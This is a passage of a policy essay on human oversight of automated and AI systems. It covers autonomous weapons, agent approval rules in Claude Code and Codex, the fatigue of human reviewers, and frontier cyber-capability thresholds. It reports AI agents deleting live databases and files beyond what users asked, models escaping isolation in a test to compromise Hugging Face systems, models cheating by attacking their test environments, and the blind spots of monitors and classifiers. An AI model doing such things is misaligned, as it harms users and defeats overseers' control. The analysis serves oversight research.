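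The UK Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry into the Tornado incident in 2004. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, because its speed and descent fitted the criteria. Those criteria were broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically but got no reply, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. The Patriot crew believed they were the target, had about a minute to decide, and fired.

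The crew had little basis for overruling the software. Their main communications equipment had not arrived from the United States, so they had a poor view of the wider air traffic. Their training had taught them to react fast and trust the system, and spent little time on false alarms. The board thought that if they had held fire a little longer, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. In that case, the delay that the directive's exemption treats as a drawback would have saved two lives.

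A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but Iraq launched few missiles. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles during the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and a crew would have good reason to doubt any alarm.

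The board recommended more operator involvement and control, which seems right provided that operators also get better information. The Patriot crew in Kuwait already had to decide whether to fire. Requiring a second officer with the same screen and training to approve the shot would probably not have changed the outcome, but a working link to the rest of the air defence network might have. In the formula's terms, r was low because the reviewers had almost no evidence except the output they were meant to review.

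The inquiries also weaken the case for exempting supervised defensive weapons from senior review. The lack of time is a reason not to require approval of each shot, but officials have years before a war to examine the classification criteria.

### What states mean by human control

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons and whose members decide by consensus. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from their expert group, the GGE on LAWS, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a person has set the target's parameters. A ship's automatic missile defence would therefore fit the description, although the draft leaves open whether to exclude certain types of systems.

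The draft would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but not a person's approval for each attack. States would have to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, stop the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, and make sure they could deactivate it in time or that it could disable itself. The warship easily meets most of these conditions. A munition that hunts people across a city for six hours would have difficulty meeting them, especially since the draft would also confine such weapons to "military objects".

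Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) called for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack human control. It also called for restoring a deleted requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for it.

The United States objected to the word "control" and, at the March session, proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to a Lieber Institute publication. American delegates argue that the laws of war already require human judgment in telling soldiers from civilians, weighing civilian harm against military gain, and taking precautions. They add that a fixed threshold would hamper forces whose enemies ignore it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* also records the American argument that states interpret "human control" and related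 terms differently.

That last argument is partly right, since one government may picture an officer approving every shot, and another a time limit programmed before launch. But "appropriate levels of human judgment" is just as open to interpretation, and the draft at least lists measures that give its phrase some content. The draft's standard is also already "context-appropriate", so the American case for flexibility works better against a single fixed threshold than against this text. In addition to careful thought before launch, the word "control" requires that someone be able to limit or stop the weapon.

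WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted over 40 states in favour of negotiating a treaty on the basis of the draft at the start of the March session and over 70 by the end. In September, however, the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). By 谭's account of the same report, they also removed references to predictable and reliable operation and to ethical considerations, in a closed meeting to which each brought about ten lawyers.

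The convention's review conference in Geneva in November was supposed to decide what to do next. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a protocol or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law already covers these weapons.

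In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who openly favours a treaty, traces how the wording changed through the final night of talks. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone.

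The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write the instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should bind them. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The ICRC's disappointment seems more justified, because any one state can still block a binding text in 2028. Supporters could negotiate a treaty in a forum that does not require consensus, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

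### Nuclear weapons

Several of the same governments have agreed on nearly the same words about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to keeping human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Both were political statements, not treaties, and Russia joined neither.

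States found it easier to agree on human control of nuclear launches partly because the decision is so clear. They argue about whether a drone that follows a truck has selected a target, but not about what counts as launching a nuclear missile. A mistaken launch could kill millions and could not be reversed. Few states have nuclear weapons, and their leaders already keep the launch decision for themselves, so the promise rules out nothing they wanted to automate.

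The risk of waiting also differs from the warship's. A country with nuclear submarines at sea can still retaliate after a first strike, so its president has some reason to wait for better information. A government that feared losing all its missiles in the first few minutes might find the promise harder to make.

The American and Chinese formula, however, covers only the decision to use the weapons and doesn't mention the software that warns of an attack. If that software showed incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, the president would still make the decision, but in much the same position as the Patriot crew.

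In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be a false alarm, partly because the system showed only five missiles and he expected a real attack to be far larger. The word "informing" in the 2022 commitment helps to some extent to protect this kind of check, in which a person has their own reason to doubt the machine.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

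A dispute in 2026 raised the question of whether a supplier may limit how an army uses its product. Anthropic's terms for the US military prohibited using its Claude models to power fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.

In a statement of 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he argued that current frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and said the company had offered to work with the department on improving them. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. He also said it would not let any company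 dictate the terms of its operational decisions.

According to their own statements, Anthropic and the department disagreed less about what should happen than about how to guarantee it. Anthropic wanted the limits in a contract, which the department could not change alone. The department wanted to rely on the law and its own policies.

The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different statute. Both rulings were interim, and neither settled who may set the limits.

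OpenAI's agreement with the department instead refers to existing policy requirements for human control, according to a Lieber Institute analysis. Much of the category is therefore defined by documents such as Directive 3000.09, which the department writes itself and which the White House has told it to rewrite.

The June memorandum strengthened the department's position by requiring contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly modify an AI system on which the military depends. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law permits, but can grant exceptions for up to a year. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what that system may lawfully do. As of June,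 the company, the executive, the courts and Congress were all still candidates for that role, and he favours Congress.

The department's strongest point is about accountability, since voters can remove a president but not a software company's board, and a commander can't risk a supplier withdrawing a tool in the middle of an operation. Anthropic's strongest point is that a developer may know more than its customer about how often a model fails, and a company can ordinarily decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. Both points can be right. A supplier that openly refuses a use before signing a contract gives the army time to buy elsewhere, while one that switches a system off during a war does not. The memorandum's language on preventing use doesn't clearly distinguish between these cases.

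Amodei defended Anthropic's limit on weapons by arguing that models were not reliable enough, so a sufficiently reliable model would remove that objection. People who think a machine should never choose to kill someone would still object, however accurate its choices were.

### The military exclusion in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not cover these questions, because Article 2(3) excludes systems marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whether the user is an army or a private contractor.

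The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company sells an army a program that recognises faces in drone footage, the Act doesn't apply. But it does apply if the police later use the same program to identify people in a crowd, and remote biometric identification is on the high-risk list where the Act doesn't ban it. When a product is sold for both military and civilian purposes, the Act covers the civilian one. In this respect the exclusion, like the Act's high-risk list, depends on how a system is used.

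The legislature gave two main reasons in the Act's preamble. The first is that national security remains the responsibility of each member state under the EU treaties, which does limit what the EU can regulate. The second is that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. That division of labour was reasonable in principle, but the conference in Geneva has put off any specific international rules until at least 2028.

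Until then, an EU member state's army that buys target-selection software must follow any policy its government has adopted and the general laws of war, which include a duty to review the legality of new weapons. The Act's detailed duty to design for human oversight will not apply to such weapons, though it will apply to software their manufacturers use to sort CVs.

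## AI agents: which actions need a person's approval

Companies that sell AI agents mostly decide for themselves when the software must stop and ask a person. One request can lead to hundreds of actions, such as reading a file, running a program or sending a message. European and American laws classify systems or decisions, but an agent's settings have to classify individual actions, and nobody knows in advance which ones the agent will try.

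Products determine which actions need a person's approval in three ways, usually in combination. A fixed list may let the agent read files freely but never erase a whole disk without asking. The user can add permissions, such as letting the agent run a project's tests at any time. A second AI model, called a classifier, can assess each proposed action in context. The coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, combine these methods differently.

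### The rules in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several modes for Claude Code. Manual mode requires the user's approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Most interactive sessions now start in auto mode, which applies its rules in a fixed order. The user's own rules come first and can allow a particular command, forbid it or require approval for it. Next, the agent may read files and edit those in its working directory (the folder where the session started), apart from some protected ones. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier.

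By default, the classifier blocks production deployments (which change the live version of a service), mass deletions in cloud storage, and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. The user can lift many of these blocks by naming the exact action. In Anthropic's example, asking the agent to "force-push this branch" authorises it to overwrite the project's shared history, but asking it to "clean up the repo" does not. Organisations can also set hard blocks that no request can lift. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

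Codex relies more on a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces. Under the usual preset in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can edit files and run commands inside its working folder without asking, but needs approval to change files elsewhere or use the network. It also needs approval for any connected-app action labeled "destructive".

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an optional setting that sends most of these requests to a second AI agent instead of the user. This agent can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions, approves high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorisation, and refuses critical ones.

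Codex's main rule is about where an action takes effect, while Claude Code's classifier also considers what the action does and whether the user wanted it. A rule about location is easier to enforce, and Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, prefers sandboxes because an AI model's judgment can vary from one run to the next. But a sandbox applies the same rules to everything inside it. Codex includes temporary folders in the agent's workspace, so the agent can empty them without approval. Claude Code's classifier blocks bulk deletions in those folders, presumably because other programs may still need the files.

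Neither product's rules depend much on what the work is for. An agent could read 87 job applications and save a ranking to a file in its working folder without a person's approval, since the rules allow both reading and editing there. This makes sense for protecting computers, because a file is easy to change back. But ranking applicants is high-risk under the EU's AI Act, and the Commission's draft guidelines would consider the agent's linked steps together.

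### Deleting a folder in three places

Suppose an agent proposes the command `rm -r results`, which deletes a folder called "results" and everything in it. The consequences depend on whether the command runs in a scratch folder, in a shared code base or on a hospital's live server.

| | Scratch folder | Shared code base | Hospital's live server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the files | The agent, an hour ago | Several developers, over years | The laboratory's software, all day |
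| Other copies | None, and nobody needs one | The project's version history, except for recent unsaved changes | Last night's backup, if it works |
| Who needs them now | Nobody | The developers | Doctors reading blood tests |
| Time to undo | A minute to produce them again | Minutes, but unsaved changes are gone | Hours, during which a doctor may miss a result |

A rule that requires approval for every deletion would interrupt people constantly over scratch files. A rule that allows every deletion would eventually cost the hospital its blood tests. To tell the cases apart, an approval rule needs facts about the setting:

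- **Where the path really leads.** SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an accident involving junctions, which are links that make one folder point to another.
- **Whether the system is live.** Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it.
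- **Whether a usable copy exists.** In the same case, backups saved only part of the data.
- **Who else depends on the files**, and whether the agent made them itself.
- **What the user asked for.** Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies.

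The command itself contains almost none of this information, but software can look up some of it. Claude Code tests reversibility directly. Before a command like this one runs, it checks whether the project has changes missing from its version history and passes the result to the classifier. Codex applies the same idea more crudely, recommending free editing in folders under version control and read-only access elsewhere. That would protect the hospital's folder, but it would also protect a worthless scratch folder with no version history.

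The organisation has to supply other facts, such as which servers are sensitive. By default, Claude Code's classifier treats a server as sensitive if "prod" or "production" is a whole word in its name, so it counts `prod-db` but not `webprod01`. It would not count a hospital server called `ward-results-2` until someone added it to the settings.

The classifier also lacks some information by design. In the requests that Claude Code itself sends, Anthropic removes the contents of files the agent has read, so that hostile text in a file cannot influence the decision. As a result, the classifier may receive only a command to delete "results" when the agent has just read a patient's blood test.

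Organisations that have applied Anthropic's HIPAA settings for health data start in Manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise. In that mode a person reviews the agent's actions, but a reviewer who sees only the command has no more information than the classifier had. The reviewer also needs to see the full path, the name of the machine and the date of the last working backup.

### What people approve

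Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the largest measurement of agents' actions. It used Claude to classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on Claude. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of cases, but this is an upper bound because Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

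Even at a share of 0.8%, an agent that took 200 actions would have an 80% chance of taking at least one irreversible action if such actions were spread evenly. In practice, the rate depends on the agent's work. An agent that answers customers may take an irreversible action every few minutes, while one that searches documents may take none. Irreversible actions aren't always harmful, as the scratch folder shows. Because the researchers classified each call separately, they could not detect harm that builds up over many harmless-looking steps.

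In the same study, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step (human in the loop) to watching and stepping in (human on the loop).

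That interpretation is plausible, and watching an agent can work well when it spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong program, but it doesn't help when a mistake happens too fast for a person to stop. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports a mistake that took nine seconds.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users who still see approval prompts approve 97% of them. An earlier figure was 93%. These rates don't prove that people are careless, since a careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly all requests were safe. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it handles. Measuring how many errors people catch requires deliberately adding known errors to the requests they review.

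Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment without knowing what the study measured. Once per session, the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so r in the review formula would fall by more than two thirds within a long session.

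The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so a hospital's administrator might well do better. But the stakes were equally low at the start and end of each session, so they don't explain the decline, which probably came from tiredness or habit.

The company also graded the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from 0 (such as overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). Deleting rows from a live database rated 7. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

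When Anthropic tested an earlier version of its classifier on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer missed about 10% of similar artificial cases.

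Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell agents and benefit when customers let the agents run longer. Anthropic published the tester study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. In the same article, it reported that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more code changes, and that its agent beat OpenAI's in a security test it had commissioned. The figures may still be accurate, and both companies also published their classifiers' failures. But the companies hold the data and choose what to measure, so an outside study of developers working on their own projects would be especially valuable.

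Much of the evidence is also about programming. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls Anthropic sampled, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Developers can run a program to see whether it works, but there's often no equivalent test for legal advice or a treatment plan.

### The supply of reviewers

Software companies also have a later checkpoint, where a colleague traditionally reviews a proposed change, called a pull request, before it joins the shared code. An independent study of this checkpoint at one company suggests what happens when agents produce more code than people can read.

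*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. The company reached that goal after ten months, when it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

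| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests more than tripled. The number that received a written comment from a person rose by roughly two thirds, so the reviewers weren't doing less work, but the number that received none roughly quadrupled. Both before and after, a person approved about half of all pull requests with no comment.

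The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Automated review may have made up for the missing human attention, or many of the old reviews may have caught little. The damage may also not have appeared yet, because reversals are a poor measure of security holes and of code that nobody understands. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop. They studied one company, which gave its developers unlimited AI budgets, and the developers chose when to start using the tools.

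*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the same pattern in other organisations, where having more code to review leads to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. It also reports that organisations disagree about how to respond. The company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review code, while others insist that a person stay accountable at every step.

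A rule that requires human approval takes up people's attention, and agents' output grows much faster than the attention available to review it. For example, Claude Code's classifier by default blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved. An approval satisfies that rule whether the person spent an hour reading the code or only clicked a button.

### How better agents change the list

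Some actions stop needing a person's approval as products develop. In March 2026, the default rules that Willison quoted blocked Claude Code from sending changes straight to a project's main branch, because that bypasses review. Anthropic now allows it by default. The change may be due as much to convenience as to better models.

Later versions of Claude Code also block attempts to obtain a cloud machine's own credentials or to connect to neighbouring systems that the agent did not start. A weaker agent would seldom have got far enough to try either. OpenAI has also tightened its settings by removing a shortcut that many scripts had used to run Codex without any approval prompts (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*).

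An invented example shows how both can be right. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake once in 1,000 actions and takes 50 actions per task. About one task in 20 then contains a mistake. Its successor makes a mistake only once in 5,000 actions, but people give it tasks that take 1,000 actions, so nearly one task in five contains a mistake. The fivefold drop in mistakes per action weakens the case for checking each action, but tasks are now almost four times as likely to go wrong, so the case for some check on the task as a whole is stronger.

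Greater access then makes each mistake more damaging. An agent that drafts a script can lose an afternoon's work. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes one that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. Nobody would have given an older agent that access, though it may have made more mistakes.

People extend this trust gradually, and not only because of new models. Between October 2025 and January 2026, Claude Code's very longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and Anthropic found that the increase was smooth across model releases. Its sample of customers' agents also suggests that people supervise difficult work less than easy work. A person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler.

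### Approving an action, a plan, a budget or a set of permissions

Requiring a person to approve every action gives them the most control in theory, but can leave them little time to examine each one. In OpenAI's illustration of its own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval to go outside it. The automatic reviewer refused seven of the 720. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases, and the other three reached the user. Approving all 720 by hand, at ten seconds each, would take two hours. Spending ten minutes on each of the three would take half an hour and give the user time to check details such as what a folder contains.

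This trade-off is worthwhile only if the reviewer picks the right three. A dangerous request that the reviewer approves never reaches a person, and neither does anything harmful the agent does inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer, and that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

A person can instead approve a plan before the agent starts. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts, so they seem to read the plans. Many of those rejections may only mean that the user wanted a different design, so the figure doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous actions. Plans also leave out details. "Remove outdated results" sounds sensible whether the folder is on a laptop or in a hospital, and once the user approves the plan, Claude Code can carry it out in auto mode. For the plan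 to be a safeguard on the live server, it would have to name the machine and the folder, and the agent would have to ask for approval again if either changed.

A budget limits how many files, how much money or how many hours the agent can use before it must ask again. The draft international text on autonomous weapons applies the same idea by limiting the number of engagements. A budget can work even if nobody predicted the mistake. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, an agent allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At that rate, a limit of 100 deletions would have stopped it in about a fifth of a second. But a budget that counts actions doesn't help when a single command erases a database.

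Permissions limit what an agent can reach. An agent without the password for the live server can't delete the blood tests stored there, even if a tired reviewer approves the deletion. But people loosen permissions to avoid being interrupted. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with nearly all checks off, and OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own staff allowed every command that begins with "python", which covers almost anything a computer can do. Strict permissions therefore work best when they don't interrupt routine work.

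Anthropic argues that regulators should ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively, rather than require a person to approve every action. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its tester study does support the case against approving every action, since someone who has already clicked through 50 prompts is a poor safeguard. However, if an action is irreversible and takes nine seconds, a person has to approve it beforehand because monitoring won't allow them to intervene in time.

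The hospital should keep the agent off the live server by default and require separate approval for each deletion there, from someone who knows what the server does. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In the scratch folder, it is enough to give the agent permission to delete anything it has created. In the shared code base, which falls between the two, the agent can delete files whose current version is in the project's history but should ask before deleting any others.

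An approval rule also needs a default for when nobody answers. If Claude Code's agent tries to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory, a prompt in the terminal asks for approval. If nobody answers within two minutes, Claude Code blocks the deletion and the agent carries on with other work. Refusing by default suits deletions because they can nearly always wait, but it would be much less suitable for an agent trying to shut down an overheating machine.

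## Frontier models: categories set by what a model can do

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, cannot list in advance what people will do with them, so they define their categories by capability instead of use. The EU's list of high-risk uses works partly because a company that sells hiring software has to say it is for hiring, but someone who wants to use a model to break into a hospital's network will not declare that purpose.

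Suppose a new model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs the hospital. The hospital's security team could use it to repair the flaws, and a criminal gang could use it to break in. Both might ask it nearly the same questions. Under a capability-based rule, the developer needs safeguards as soon as the model has this ability, even if nobody has used it yet. People must then review the developer's own decisions about whether to keep training the model, whether to release it, and to whom. The drawback is that the safeguards also affect the many customers who only want help with ordinary programming.

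### Thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company revised in April 2025, has two levels of cyber capability. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It is "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
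- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI says a High model needs safeguards before release that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. A board committee oversees the decision.

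*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 revision, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model. OpenAI had to decide much of that response in the summer of 2026, when it was already training such a model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets four thresholds, none of them for cyber attacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. Another covers AI systems that could plausibly sabotage something important because people rely on them heavily and give them access to sensitive assets. The last covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic calls these "capability or usage" thresholds, and the sabotage threshold depends as much on how people use a system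 as on what it can do. Anthropic addresses the requirements of SB 53, California's law on frontier models, in separate documents.

Crossing one of these thresholds has less definite consequences than it once did. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the company could release a model that had passed a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. For weapons that require no new science, it plans to keep its existing filters, access controls and security. For automated research, its plans include logging all critical development work and publishing risk reports.

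Anthropic says it made the change because, if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That is a real problem, but any company could make the same argument at any time. Anthropic limits its own use of the argument somewhat by promising to delay a model that passes the research threshold if clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have such a model.

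Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors' models already pose.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its small range, which requires a 32-step attack that the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. The model finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

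The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the limits of this result. The network was weakly defended, the model already had access to it, nobody was trying to stop the attack, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, vulnerable networks by itself, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

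The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's model soon became the second to complete the range, and that the institute sees such abilities increasingly as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer cannot stay below a cyber threshold just by leaving hacking out of the training.

The institute then spent five months working with a security company to build a harder range, Zero Energy. The new range has stronger controls and, unlike the earlier one, no weakness that the designers planted for a model to find. In the table, the results for the newer Mythos version and GPT-5.5 come from Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and the rest come from the institute.

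| Model | Small, weakly defended network | Hardened network |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | | 12 of 12 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute's chief executive wrote that his team had expected the cyber range "to hold for a lot longer".

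Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least about 78% under those conditions, which favoured the model. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the testers had switched off the safeguards meant to stop customers from using the model this way. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The runs also used only one network, so they give little evidence of how many others the model could hack.

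Switching off the safeguards makes sense when a test is meant to classify what a model can do. Safeguards can fail, and anyone who stole the model could remove them, so the developer needs to know what the model could do without them. A separate test has to establish how well the safeguards work.

### How OpenAI reached "Critical"

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions during training and testing.

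OpenAI had reason to be cautious because, in a recent internal test with reduced safeguards, other OpenAI models had got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to target it. OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI also built a test from 20 newer flaws, on which Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and worked out how to exploit them.

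An outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gave a more mixed picture. It reports that the success rate on Irregular's hard challenges, which use real software and hardware, rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group. Given these results, someone could reasonably argue that GPT-6 Astra does not yet defeat "many" well-protected systems. The framework doesn't specify how many are enough or how well protected they must be.

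But a model needs to meet only one of the two conditions. The UK institute's test is closer to the second, which is about carrying out a whole attack from a general goal, and the institute thinks its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models. OpenAI was also right to act in August, when it could not rule the capability out but had no proof of it, given the harm a mistake could cause. Waiting for proof would have meant three more weeks of development under weaker controls.

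### Release and access after the rating

Although Astra was rated Critical, OpenAI made it generally available on 3 September, after delaying parts of its development and release (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber functions. Other defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI based its case for release on the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to get round them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success. The actual chance should be lower, because the attempts would not be independent and OpenAI also uses filters and applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts.

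Other tests concerned what the model might do unprompted. OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, and Astra in none.

The rating also added new points of human review. If OpenAI's monitor flags possible unauthorised activity by Astra, it pauses the task, and users of ChatGPT or Codex may have to review the action before the task continues. For customers who run the model through their own software, the task stops without that option. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that this could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the new monitoring adds about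 20% in computing overhead.

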